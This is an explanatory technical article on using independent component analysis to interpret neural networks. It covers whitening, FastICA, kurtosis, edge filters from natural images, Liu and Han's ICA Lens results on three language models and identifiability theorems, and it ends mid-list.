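# Independent component analysis as a tool for interpreting vision models and other neural networks

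## What does independent component analysis look for?

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for recovering separate signals from measurements that mix them together. The textbook example is a room with two people talking and two microphones, each of which records a weighted sum of the two voices. The task is to recover the voices from the recordings without knowing the weights. Hyvärinen and Oja explain in *Independent Component Analysis* (2000) that it is enough to assume that the voices are statistically independent and that their values do not follow a bell curve. By then, researchers had used ICA to remove eye blinks and heartbeats from magnetic recordings of the brain, and to look for hidden factors in the weekly cash flow of 40 shops.

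More recently, ICA has been used to interpret artificial neural networks. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied it to three language models and recovered patterns that people could mostly interpret, without training a second network to find them. Whether the method also works on image or speech networks, or on brain recordings, depends on both the data and what ICA optimizes for. The mathematics of what it optimizes for is fairly simple.

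When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation, with one number for each of the layer's units. GPT-2 Small, an old and much-studied language model from OpenAI, has layers 768 units wide, so each token (a word or a piece of one) gets 768 numbers per layer. An image network produces a similar list for a whole picture or for each patch of it.

Individual units are mostly hard to interpret because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. There is no strong reason to expect otherwise, since the next layer takes weighted sums of all the units and can use a property of the input that lies along any weighted combination of them. Such a combination is called a direction, and projecting an activation onto it gives one number, the score. Researchers hope that some directions respond to one recognisable thing even where no single unit does.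 But a 768-dimensional space has infinitely many directions, so they need a way to choose which to examine. The usual method today is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. ICA is an older method that chooses directions by the shape of their score distributions.

### A mixture of independent sources

ICA starts from a guess about how the data came about:

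x = As

Here x is the activation, s is a list of hidden sources (in the basic version, as many as there are units) and A is a fixed matrix of mixing weights. Only x is observed, but anyone who knew A could compute the sources as s = Wx, where W is the inverse of A. Each component therefore has two vectors. Its row of W is used to compute its score from an activation, and its column of A is the pattern it adds to the activation when it is active. The two vectors generally point in different directions, and Liu and Han distinguish them as a "reading map" and a "writing map".

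Two sources are independent if the value of one carries no information about the value of the other. Formally, their joint probability density factorises as p(s₁, s₂) = p₁(s₁)p₂(s₂). Independence is a much stronger condition than zero correlation. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of a pair of numbers that takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally often. The two numbers have zero correlation, but they are dependent because whenever one is non-zero the other must be zero.

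Some things about the sources no amount of data can settle. Doubling a source and halving its column of A leaves x exactly as it was, so the scale is arbitrary, and by convention every source has variance one. Flipping the sign of both leaves x unchanged too. So does listing the sources in another order. In a neural network this means that "component 17" has no significance as a number, and that the positive and negative ends of a component are interchangeable until somebody looks at what drives each. (Liu and Han label the two ends separately, because they can respond to different things.)

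The model is close to the physics of voices in a room, but for a neural network it is only a guess, since nobody built the layer by adding up independent sources. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024) also notes that full independence can be too strict a requirement in some applications. Hyvärinen and Oja point out that the method recovers the independent sources if the model holds, and otherwise still finds maximally non-Gaussian directions, which statisticians had long searched for under the name of projection pursuit.

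### Centre, whiten, rotate

Centring means subtracting the average activation, so that every coordinate has mean zero. Whitening comes next: a linear rescaling after which all coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance one. Take the covariance matrix of the centred activations and factor it as UDUᵀ. The columns of U are the perpendicular axes that principal component analysis (PCA) returns, and the diagonal matrix D holds the variance along each. The whitened activation is then

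z = U D^(−1/2) Uᵀ x

which turns the data onto those axes, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, and turns the data back. A cloud of points shaped like a cigar becomes equally wide in every direction.

These uncorrelated coordinates are the sources only by luck. If Q is any rotation, the covariance of Qz is QIQᵀ, which is again the identity matrix I, so the rotated data are just as white. In *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, Comon (1994) described PCA as a method that can impose independence only up to second order, meaning variances and correlations. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With n units, the matrix A has n² entries, but the covariance matrix supplies only n(n+1)/2 distinct numbers. For GPT-2 Small, that is 589,824 unknowns and 295,296 equations. Whitening therefore determines about half of the unknowns and leaves a rotation with 294,528 free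 angles.

If two independent sources are each spread evenly over the same interval, their joint distribution fills a square. Mixing them shears the square into a parallelogram. Whitening turns the parallelogram back into a square, but a tilted one, and only the angle of the tilt remains to be found.

ICA relies on the central limit theorem to find that angle. Sums of independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution, so a mixture of two sources is usually closer to normal than the sources were. ICA therefore rotates the axes until the distribution of the scores is as far from normal as possible, which should separate the sources. Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer (2009) call this only an intuition in *Natural Image Statistics*, because the theorem strictly concerns sums of infinitely many terms.

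Among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, meaning it is the least structured. A variable's negentropy J is the amount by which its entropy falls short of that maximum. For uncorrelated coordinates y₁, …, yₙ of variance one, the mutual information, which measures all the dependence between them, equals a constant minus J(y₁) + … + J(yₙ), and the constant is the same for every rotation. The rotation that makes the coordinates most non-Gaussian, as measured by their total negentropy, therefore also makes them as independent as possible.

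Negentropy is hard to estimate from data, so in practice some simpler measure, called a contrast, takes its place. The classical one is excess kurtosis. For a score y with mean zero and variance one it is

mean(y⁴) − 3

and it comes to zero for a normal distribution. It is positive when the score sits near zero most of the time and occasionally shoots far out, and negative when the distribution is flat. Its weakness is the fourth power. Suppose 10,000 scores follow a perfect normal distribution and one stray value of 20 slips in among them. The excess kurtosis jumps from zero to nearly 15 on the strength of a single point.

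Another contrast is log cosh y, the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine. It behaves like y²/2 near zero and like |y| further out, so the same stray value barely changes its average. The algorithm compares that average with the one for a normal distribution, about 0.375, and treats a difference in either direction as a sign of non-normality. Liu and Han used this contrast.

FastICA, the standard algorithm, finds the ICA rotation by repeating a short calculation on the whitened data. For one component it goes like this:

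1. Pick a random vector w of length one.
2. Replace w by mean[z g(wᵀz)] − mean[g′(wᵀz)] w, where g is the slope of the contrast (for log cosh, g is the function tanh) and g′ is the slope of g.
3. Rescale w to length one.
4. Go back to step 2 until the old and new w lie along the same line.

FastICA finds all the components at once by updating many such vectors together and making them perpendicular again after every round. Without that step, several vectors would converge to the same component. FastICA has no learning rate to tune, and it converges very fast if the model x = As holds.

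### Why at most one source may be Gaussian

Independent component analysis fails when the sources are Gaussian. The density of whitened Gaussian data depends only on the distance from the centre, so the cloud of points is round and looks the same after any rotation. Uncorrelated variables that are jointly Gaussian are also independent, so whitening already makes the components independent, and no rotation is better than another.

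The sources are identifiable, up to order, sign and scale, if at most one of them is Gaussian. Comon's theorem made this rule precise, and *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) restates it. One Gaussian source is allowed because the other sources fix their own axes, which leaves only one perpendicular axis for it in whitened space. With two Gaussian sources, a plane is left over, and the choice of axes within it is arbitrary. According to *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation*, Comon's proof rests on the Darmois–Skitovitch theorem, a classical result about when two different sums of the same independent variables can be independent of each other.

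The rule matters in practice because the algorithm does not flag data that violate it. If 50 dimensions of a layer contain only Gaussian noise, a full ICA fit will still return components for them, and a second run may well return a different set.

### Why a non-Gaussian direction might mean something

The usual argument for why a person should be able to interpret the components starts from a result about random directions. Diaconis and Freedman (1984) proved in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* that, under suitable conditions, most projections of high-dimensional data look approximately normal, even when the data themselves are far from normal. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives versions of the result for a fixed number of points and dimensions. A random direction puts a little weight on every variable, and the sum of these many small contributions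 tends to be approximately normal.

Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, showed exactly when most projections look normal. As the number of dimensions grows, the squared lengths of two independently drawn data vectors, divided by the dimension, must converge to the same constant, and their inner product divided by the dimension must converge to zero. This means the vectors must be about equally long and nearly perpendicular. Dümbgen and Zerial read the result partly as a warning that data can be full of structure even when every projection someone happens to try looks normal, so trying random directions is a poor way to find that structure.

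By contrast, a direction that responds to one specific thing has scores near zero on most inputs and large scores on a few, so its distribution is far from a bell curve. Liu and Han build their method on this difference. They reason that interpretable directions are selective, and that selective directions should stand out because most other directions have nearly normal scores.

To measure this effect, suppose a feature is either on or off, and is on for a share p of inputs. After rescaling to mean zero and variance one, its excess kurtosis is 1/(p(1−p)) − 6. If the feature is on 1% of the time, "on" lies almost ten standard deviations from the mean and the excess kurtosis is about 95. When independent variables are added, their unnormalised excess kurtoses (before dividing by the squared variance) also add, and multiplying a variable by a number a multiplies its unnormalised excess kurtosis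 by a⁴. An equal mix of two such features, with weights of 1/√2 to keep the variance at one, therefore has an excess kurtosis of 2 × ¼ × 95, or about 47.5, and an equal mix of a hundred has an excess kurtosis of about 0.95.

| Share of inputs on which the feature is on | Excess kurtosis, one feature | Equal mix of 2 | Equal mix of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 995 | 497.5 | 9.95 |
| 1% | 95 | 47.5 | 0.95 |
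| 10% | 5.1 | 2.6 | 0.05 |
| about 21% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −2 | −1 | −0.02 |

For the 1% features, excess kurtosis rises steadily from 47.5 to 95 as the search turns from the half-and-half mix towards either feature. A random direction through a thousand such features would average only about 0.28, and its distribution would be hard to tell from a normal one by eye, which is a small example of the Diaconis–Freedman effect.

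The feature in the fourth row is on for about 21% of inputs and has an excess kurtosis of exactly zero. Kurtosis alone therefore cannot detect it, although a variable with only two values is obviously not normal. Log cosh detects this feature weakly, but it has a similar gap for features that are on between 22% and 23% of the time. Many useful properties of an image, such as whether it was taken indoors, could easily apply to a fifth of a dataset.

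Heavy tails can also appear simply because the data vectors differ in length. In that case, Dümbgen and Zerial's theorem gives a mixture of normal distributions of different widths instead of a single normal distribution, and such a mixture has positive excess kurtosis. If half the activations are twice as long as the other half, and nothing else distinguishes them, a typical random direction has an excess kurtosis of about 1.1, more than that of the equal mix of a hundred real features in the example. So an excess kurtosis of, say, 1 or 2 means little until somebody has measured random directions on the same data or removed the differences in length.

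Liu and Han scaled every activation to length one and then compared three kinds of direction in each model. Activations along random directions were close to normally distributed. Directions from public sparse autoencoders had clearly higher excess kurtosis, and ICA directions had the highest, as expected, since ICA optimises for non-Gaussianity. The sparse autoencoder result is better evidence that readable directions tend to be non-Gaussian, because people had found those directions readable and sparse autoencoders are not trained to maximise kurtosis.

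A non-Gaussian direction is not necessarily interpretable, because a few extreme inputs can produce a very high kurtosis. An interpretable direction may also be Gaussian, since a quantity that varies smoothly, such as how formal a text is, might well follow a bell curve. Non-Gaussianity is a reason to look at a direction, but a person still has to check what it responds to.

### Edges in photographs

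This idea first worked on images using raw pixels, well before anyone applied it to the layers of a modern network. In *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, Bell and Sejnowski (1997) asked why the visual cortex of cats and monkeys contains cells that respond to edges. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow had suggested that the brain recodes images into features that are as independent of each other as possible. If Barlow was right, ICA on ordinary photographs should produce edge detectors.

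They took four photographs of trees, leaves and the like, converted them to greyscale, and cut out 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels, so each patch was a vector of 144 numbers. They centred and whitened the patches with the formula above, then learned the remaining rotation with infomax, an algorithm that has much the same goal as FastICA but works by a different method. Infomax passes the scores through an S-shaped function and adjusts the weights until the outputs carry as much information as possible. The run took two hours on a workstation of the time.

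Most of the resulting 144 filters were small, oriented edge detectors, each confined to one part of the patch. PCA on the same pixels gave wave patterns that stretched across the whole patch, and whitening alone gave filters that each compare a single pixel with its surroundings. All three methods produce uncorrelated outputs, so decorrelation alone cannot explain why only the ICA filters look like edges. The mean excess kurtosis was 3.74 for the PCA filters, 4.5 for whitening alone and 10.04 for ICA.

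Even the PCA figure is well above zero, and differences in length probably account for a good part of it. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that some parts of a photograph, such as a clear sky, vary much less than others, and that this alone is enough to turn a normal distribution of scores into a heavy-tailed one. The rise from 4.5 to 10.04 is harder to explain this way, since both figures come from the same whitened patches and differ only by a rotation.

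The filters resemble the receptive fields of simple cells, the neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to an edge at a particular place and angle. Bell and Sejnowski were fairly cautious about this resemblance. Their filters were mostly very fine, whereas real cells span several octaves from coarse to fine, and the eye does not sample the world in random square patches. The learning rule also requires information to flow back from the outputs, and it is hard to see how real neurons would do this. But the basic finding has held up on more data. Hyvärinen and colleagues used 50,000 patches of 32 × 32 pixels and again obtained localised and oriented features, this time at several scales.

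They also describe an exception, the average brightness of a patch. Most studies subtract it beforehand, but if it is left in, it comes out as a separate component. Its distribution is often close to flat, with negative kurtosis (an exactly uniform distribution has −1.2). Few properties of an image are easier to interpret, yet a method that rewarded only heavy tails would get it wrong. The general form of ICA accepts any departure from a normal distribution, whether flat or heavy-tailed, but Bell and Sejnowski's algorithm assumed that every component had heavy tails. A year earlier, Bruno Olshausen and David Field had obtained very similar filters by looking for sparse scores, without requiring them to be independent or even uncorrelated, so it was unclear from the start whether sparsity or independence was producing the edges.

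## What did it find in language models?

An early test on a language model made ICA look weak. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) argued for sparse autoencoders and compared them with other methods, including ICA. They used Pythia-70M, a small language model from the research group EleutherAI. Most of the activations came from its residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

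To score each direction automatically, they gave GPT-4 text fragments on which the direction was strongly active, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of what seemed to trigger it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the direction's activity on ten other fragments, five on which it was strongly active and five chosen at random. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

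In the early layers, the sparse autoencoder's directions scored far higher than ICA or PCA directions, random directions or single units. ICA did about as well in layer 4, and by layer 5, the last, the autoencoder had almost no advantage left. ICA was the best of the alternatives, which Cunningham and colleagues attributed to its search for non-Gaussian directions. *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* (2023), an earlier post by the same group, examined the neurons inside one of Pythia's layers instead of the residual stream, and found that ICA directions were no easier to explain than single neurons.

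The comparison may have favored the autoencoders in two ways. First, an autoencoder's entry stays at zero until its input passes a threshold, which filters out noise, while an ICA score is nearly always slightly above or below zero. Cunningham and colleagues checked whether this mattered by counting only the strongest few ICA directions for each token, and the gap barely narrowed. Second, ICA was fitted on less data. In the comments under *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, the post that announced the paper, one of the researchers explained that they had found no working version of ICA for graphics cards, so they used a standard software package and gave ICA 10 to 50 times less data than the autoencoders. The researcher thought ICA might beat their baseline if it were fitted on more data.

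Liu and Han blame the problem on the software and the lack of thorough evaluation. Lack of data was probably not the main cause, since the 2023 fits used about four million residual-stream activations, and Liu and Han later needed only one million per layer for larger models.

### Getting the algorithm to settle

Liu and Han fitted ICA to GPT-2 Small, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each residual-stream layer, they recorded activations at a million random positions in a collection of mixed text. They also fitted ICA to the embedding layer, which holds one fixed vector per token regardless of context.

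Standard FastICA stops only when every component has stopped moving between rounds. In a layer with 768 components, a single one that keeps swinging back and forth is enough to make the whole fit fail. Liu and Han made three changes:

- **Row normalisation.** They divide each activation by its length before centring and whitening. A few tokens in language models have enormous activations, and without this step those tokens dominate the fit.
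- **A 95th-percentile rule.** If the strict test fails, they accept the layer as long as 95% of the components have settled. They keep the others but flag them as unstable.
- **Refitting with fewer components.** If a layer still fails, they halve the number of components and try again, down to a minimum of 16.

The table shows how many of GPT-2's 12 layers passed at full size, before any refitting.

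| Activations used | Strict rule, raw | Strict rule, normalised | With 95% rule, raw | With 95% rule, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million activations, the first two changes together raise the number of layers that converge from 2 to 10, and the total number of rounds falls by about a fifth. With 100,000 activations, normalisation made no difference to how many layers converged. Even when a fit converges, its components could still be accidents of the sample. Nine layers converged with only 1,000 activations (top row), which is far too few to pin down 768 directions. With so few points, it is easy to find directions along which one or two of them stick out, and the algorithm can settle on those.

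Normalisation discards whatever information the length carried. It also removes much of the kurtosis that comes only from differences in length, a benefit that Liu and Han do not stress.

Fitting ICA takes little data. Each sparse autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public set for Gemma 2, was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, at least 4,000 times as many as an ICA fit uses.

### Heavy tails and short contexts

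Liu and Han found that ICA directions had the highest kurtosis and random directions the lowest in all three models. They used a large baseline of 32,768 random directions per layer, but drew them in the original space rather than the whitened one, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of whitening from that of the rotation.

To find out what makes a component so non-Gaussian, they measured how much text it needs. They took the inputs on which the component scored at least half its maximum, typically about 20, and gave the model only the last token of each, then the last two, and so on up to eleven. For each input, they recorded the shortest stretch that brought the component back among the 15 strongest with its original sign, then averaged these lengths over the inputs.

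Components that need less context tend to have higher kurtosis. The rank correlation between kurtosis and context length ranged from −0.41 to −0.50, depending on the model. For example, a GPT-2 component that responds to the word "after" needs one token and has an excess kurtosis of 298. A simple on-off feature with that kurtosis would be on for about one token in 300. Another GPT-2 component, which responds when a document repeats the format of an earlier section heading, needs nearly eight tokens on average and has an excess kurtosis of 23. Early layers consist mostly of components that need a single token or a short phrase, while the components that need the most context are often most common in the middle layers.

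Liu and Han think this may explain why heavy-tailed directions are easier to interpret. If a component responds to one word, its top examples all contain that word, so the pattern is easy to see. The link between heavy tails and interpretability is weak, though. Cunningham and colleagues give the correlation between kurtosis and their automatic interpretability score as 0.24 in the text and 0.15 in a table.

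Part of the link between kurtosis and context may also come from how the test works. A component that peaks at 22 standard deviations can lose most of its score and still rank among the top 15, whereas one that peaks at 6 drops out after a smaller loss and so appears to need more context. In *Future projects*, on the ICA Lens website, the developers propose trying other criteria, which would help to show whether the test contributes to the link.

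### What people could label

A human audit gives the most direct evidence that the components are interpretable. Liu and Han drew 50 converged components at random from each model, 150 in all, and expert annotators tried to say what each one responds to. The annotators looked at the top examples, and at moderate and near-zero ones where the pattern was unclear, then wrote sentences that should activate the component and near-identical ones that should not. For the "after" component, "The puppy ran after the ball" gave a score of −22.7, the strongest of any component at that word. Replacing "after" with "through" changed the score to +1.5. Another component, which responds to video-game talk, scored above 21 on advice about when to fight a dragon and close to zero on a similarly structured sentence about leaving before dinner.

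The annotators labelled 127 of the 150 components with high confidence, 8 with medium and 7 with low, and they could not label the remaining 8. The most common kind of label, covering 54 components, was a particular word or a small group of related words. Short phrases accounted for 33 components and sentence-level patterns for 20. The other labels ranged from initial letters to the subject of a whole document.

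A second expert then tested the 127 confident labels with new sentences and found 121 supported and 6 partly supported.

These numbers are high, but Liu and Han did not run the same audit on random directions or sparse autoencoder directions, so it is hard to say how much of the success is due to ICA and how much to patient annotators. The second expert saw the first label before testing it, which makes agreement more likely. The sample also left out components that had not converged.

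The published labels show that kurtosis is a useful but imperfect guide to whether a component can be labelled. Six of the eight components that nobody could label had an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less, but one of the other two had 75. It responds to apostrophes in a pattern the annotators could not work out. A Gemma component that responds to a time expression followed by a change got a confident label even though its excess kurtosis was only 1.2.

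Liu and Han also followed the word "bank" through a paragraph that uses it four times, twice for a financial institution and twice for the edge of a river. In the embedding layer, all four are identical. In later layers, the first financial "bank" activates components for finance and organisations, and the first river "bank" activates components for water, places and sitting. The second river "bank" looks largely financial. This makes sense because the model processes text from left to right, and the preceding words are "first a bank with counters, accounts, and vaults, then a", with nothing yet about earth or water.

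One finance-related ICA component stays active from "bank" through "deposit", "check" and "cash", while the sparse autoencoder features on the same sentence mostly peak at one token or a short span. Most ICA components have a moderately similar direction in the public autoencoders, though perfect matches can't be expected because one dictionary is much larger than the other.

### Two benchmark tests

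Liu and Han ran two tests from SAEBench, the standard benchmark suite for sparse autoencoders, because a direction could be easy to label and still be of little use.

The first test is sparse probing. It takes labelled texts, such as news articles sorted by topic, picks the few features that best separate one topic from the others, and trains a simple classifier on only those features. If a method gives each concept its own direction, a few features should be enough. Liu and Han split every ICA component into its positive and negative sides so the classifier could use either. Averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with the public sparse autoencoders and consistently better than PCA. On one Gemma layer it also beat autoencoders with reduced dictionaries, which suggests that ICA's small size does not explain its performance.

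The second test, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether the features can be used to intervene. It trains a classifier for each topic, sets the features most tied to one topic to zero, and measures how much that classifier's performance drops compared with the others. If the features are good, only the target classifier gets worse. ICA beat the public autoencoders when the test removed a small or medium number of features. When it removed hundreds, the autoencoders caught up and sometimes did better. Removing that many takes out a large share of ICA's components.

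The perturbation result deserves little weight. Chanin (2026) audited the suite in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and recommends avoiding this metric altogether. With 50 features removed, scores from repeated runs on the same autoencoder varied by about 23% of their average. When 50 or more were removed, scores fell as an autoencoder trained for longer, as if training made it worse. Chanin also tested the metric on artificial activations built from known features. With ten features removed, the score had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how closely the learned directions matched the true ones. ICA's advantage therefore appears partly in the range where the metric is least informative. Liu and Han cite the audit and advise against reading the result on its own.

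Sparse probing did much better in the same audit. Its correlation with the true match was between 0.48 and 0.87 for features that the autoencoders could have learned, although it was poor at distinguishing good autoencoders from very good ones. Chanin tested only autoencoders, so there is no direct check of either metric on ICA. Still, the sparse probing results are the stronger reason to think that ICA's components are useful as well as readable.

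Liu and Han show that a carefully fitted ICA is a much more serious competitor than the early baseline suggested. Their work does not reverse the 2023 result, because they used a different model and did not repeat the automatic scoring.

### Which parts depend on text

The fitting procedure takes a table with one activation per row, and those activations could come from image patches or slices of speech as well as words. The kurtosis comparison could use them too. The two benchmark tests need labeled inputs, which are plentiful in image datasets.

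The context measure is harder to apply to images. It relies on shortening a text from the left, and an image has no reading order, so a researcher would have to cover up the surroundings of a patch instead. Labelling would also take more work, because making two photographs that differ in exactly one respect is harder than swapping one word in a sentence, which takes an annotator a few seconds.

These numbers may also partly reflect the repetition in text. Text is built from a fixed vocabulary, so the same token recurs thousands of times, and some of the highest kurtosis values in the audit belong to components for single words such as "after", "data" and "any". Patches from different photographs are almost never identical. If much of the non-Gaussianity comes from repetition, ICA will have less non-Gaussian structure to find in images.

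Liu and Han tested only language models. ICA Lens' *Future projects* list includes vision-language models as a possible next step and suggests that ICA could help reveal what the activations at image positions represent in deeper layers. In November, *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) reported a first attempt at this on visual tokens. The *Future projects* list also notes that the software loads every activation into memory at once, which becomes a problem for models with around 27 billion parameters.

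## When should ICA recover the factors a network has learned?

Liu and Han found readable components in three language models. Some theory, which has little to do with language, gives a reason to expect the same from an image classifier that their result alone does not. Several common training objectives largely determine what a network represents and leave only the axes of the representation undetermined. If only a linear map is undetermined, whitening and the ICA rotation might undo it.

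### What the training objective fixes

A classifier ends with a simple calculation. Its last layer before the output turns an input x into a list of M numbers, f(x), and each label y has its own list of M numbers, g(y). The probability of a label is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / (sum of exp(f(x)·g(y′)) over all labels y′)

where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Language models that predict the next token end the same way, with tokens as the labels.

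Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that this form almost pins down f. Suppose two separately trained networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input. Take two labels, a and b, and divide the probability of one by that of the other. The sums in the denominators cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is

(g(a) − g(b))·f(x)

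This number must be the same in both networks, so each pair of labels gives one linear equation between the two versions of f(x). With M pairs whose difference vectors are linearly independent, there are enough equations to solve for one version in terms of the other. The first network's representation is then the second's multiplied by an invertible matrix that is the same for every input.

M independent pairs require at least M + 1 labels. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens for 768 dimensions, which is more than enough, but image classifiers often have too few labels. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, so its labels can determine at most 999 dimensions. That is enough for a vision transformer with 768 numbers in its last layer, but ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, has 2,048. At least 1,049 of its dimensions have no effect on its predictions,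 and the theorem does not determine them.

The theorem also covers only the last layer, while interpretability researchers mostly want to look at earlier ones. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 and found that the last hidden layers were much closer to being linear maps of each other than three earlier layers were.

A more awkward problem is that real networks never give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that nearly identical probabilities do not guarantee similar representations. If a network gives "truck" a probability of 99.9%, swapping its tiny probabilities for "ship" and "horse" barely changes its loss. But the proof for identical probabilities uses the ratios of all of them, including the tiny ones. Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of networks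 whose predictions became almost identical (their divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001) while the average correlation between their representations, after the best linear alignment, stayed at about 0.001.

They saw something similar in two trained classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one network the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in the other between the cars and the horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, yet the aligned correlation was only 0.55. The example is rather extreme because these networks had only two dimensions to arrange ten classes in. On simulated data, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks learned more similar representations.

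### Contrastive learning and the rotation

Contrastive learning trains a network to place two versions of the same image close together and different images far apart. In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved that a network that minimises the contrastive loss recovers the hidden factors that generated each image, up to a rotation and possibly a reflection and a change of scale. They assumed that an image determines its factors, that the factors are spread evenly over a sphere, and that the factors of a matching image cluster around those of the original, following a bell-shaped distribution on the sphere.

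The proof shows that, with very many non-matching images, the loss measures how well the network predicts which factors a matching image will have. A network that predicts them as well as possible preserves the dot product between any two points, and on a sphere only rotations and reflections do that.

In simulations with ten factors, a linear fit from the learned representation explained more than 98% of the variance in the true factors, even in eleven settings that broke the result's assumptions. In one of those settings, the linear fit explained 99.6% of the variance, but the average correlation between single learned coordinates and single factors was only 58%. Zimmermann and colleagues explain that the model could not distinguish rotated versions of the factor space. ICA should be able to find the rotation that recovers the individual factors, because the factors in that simulation were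 independent and uniformly distributed over a box, which makes them non-Gaussian.

However, ICA cannot recover factors that are spread evenly over a sphere, because that distribution looks the same after any rotation, just as whitened Gaussian data do. The coordinates of a point on a unit sphere are also not independent, since their squares must add up to one. The best-known contrastive result assumes this distribution, so an argument for using ICA has to start from a version of the result that assumes a different shape, such as a box.

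Every factor must also be able to change between the two images in a matching pair, as Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Loss Is Not Enough*. If some factors always stay fixed, a distorted representation can achieve a lower loss than any faithful one. Real image pairs often break this condition. For example, cropping and recolouring a photograph of a dog never changes which animal it shows. Zaliaduonis and colleagues propose a corrected loss that allows the faithful solution but does not rule out others, so much depends on the network's architecture.

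### Removing the linear map

Suppose that two networks do agree up to a matrix, so that f′ = Af. If the covariance matrix of f is Σ, that of f′ is AΣAᵀ. Let W and W′ be the matrices that whiten the two. The whitened activations are then related by

U = W′AW⁻¹

and multiplying out UUᵀ gives the identity matrix. So U is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and whitening has removed all the stretching and shearing in A.

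After whitening, the two networks' point clouds differ only by a rotation, and the most non-Gaussian directions rotate with them. If there is only one best set of axes, ICA finds the same components in both networks, apart from order and sign.

This argument requires only a unique best set of axes. The components don't have to be independent or correspond to anything in the world.

### The same every time, or correct?

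*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two claims that earlier work often confused. A representation is statistically identifiable if every successful training run produces the same one, up to some simple transformation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the true factors behind the data. The paper gives the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. With enough data, every fit produces the same line, even though the true relationship is curved.

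Roeder and colleagues' theorem is statistical, since it compares two networks only with each other, while Zimmermann and colleagues' is structural. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) extended the structural claim to ordinary classifiers. It assumes that each class has a centre on a sphere and that the factors of its images scatter around that centre. Under these assumptions, a perfectly trained classifier recovers the factors up to a linear map.

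In simulations, a linear fit explained 99.8% of the factors' variance when there were five factors, but only 82% when there were 20, and about 66% when there were five and the classes were very tight. Reizinger and colleagues also tested two ImageNet classifiers on photographs that people had annotated with properties such as shape and texture. Simple linear classifiers could predict most of these properties from the networks better than chance, though brightness could also be predicted from raw pixels. Their success suggests that a useful direction exists, but they were trained with labels, and ICA has to find the direction without them.

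### Three theorems

Nelson and colleagues' first theorem reaches layers before the last. Cut a network at any layer and call the part before the cut the encoder and the part after it the decoder. If every training run ends with the same output, the activations at the cut also agree, up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error of at most

c √(2L + L²) Δ

The decoder can stretch or shrink the distance between two nearby activations by a factor of at most 1 + L. Δ is the largest distance between any two activations, and c depends only on the number of dimensions. To prove the result, Nelson and colleagues compose one network's decoder with the inverse of the other's, which gives a map between the two sets of activations. This map nearly preserves distances, so it must be close to a rigid map.

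The bound is very loose. In three dimensions c is about 18.8, so if a decoder distorts distances by 1%, the bound allows an error 2.7 times the width of the cloud of activations. Guaranteeing an error below a tenth of that width would require a distortion of no more than about 0.0014%. c also grows at least exponentially with the number of dimensions, and exceeds 80,000 by 20 dimensions. For a layer with hundreds of units, the theorem identifies the decoder's distortion of distances as a property that matters, but the bound is too loose to give a useful limit on the error.

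The property seems to matter in practice. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of small autoencoders on handwritten digits. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. They varied how much the decoder could distort distances, and pairs whose decoders distorted distances less agreed better. Good agreement did not depend on rebuilding the digits well, so two runs can agree on a poor representation.

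The activations must also fill a region without gaps or dents, and the decoder must be smooth and map different activations to different outputs. Classifiers are likely to violate both conditions. Nielsen and colleagues saw their CIFAR-10 images fall into separate clusters, and a good classifier gradually discards differences that do not affect the label, such as which lawn a dog is standing on. Training also determines a classifier's last layer only up to a linear map, so the limit on distortion must cover that map as well.

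Under the second theorem, two representations that agree up to a linear map with error ε will agree up to order and sign after whitening and ICA, with an error of at most Kε + K′ε². Both constants grow when some direction has very little variance, because whitening magnifies any error there. They also grow when the peak of the ICA objective is nearly flat, as it would be for almost Gaussian data, because a small change in the activations can then rotate the axes a long way. The theorem assumes that ICA converges to a sharp peak and that all such peaks differ only in order and sign. This is a fairly large assumption, since FastICA starts from random axes and may stop at different local optima. Nelson and colleagues also compared retrained models and found that ICA removed part of the mismatch.

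Only the third theorem says that the components are correct. It requires all of the following:

- The true factors are independent and non-Gaussian.
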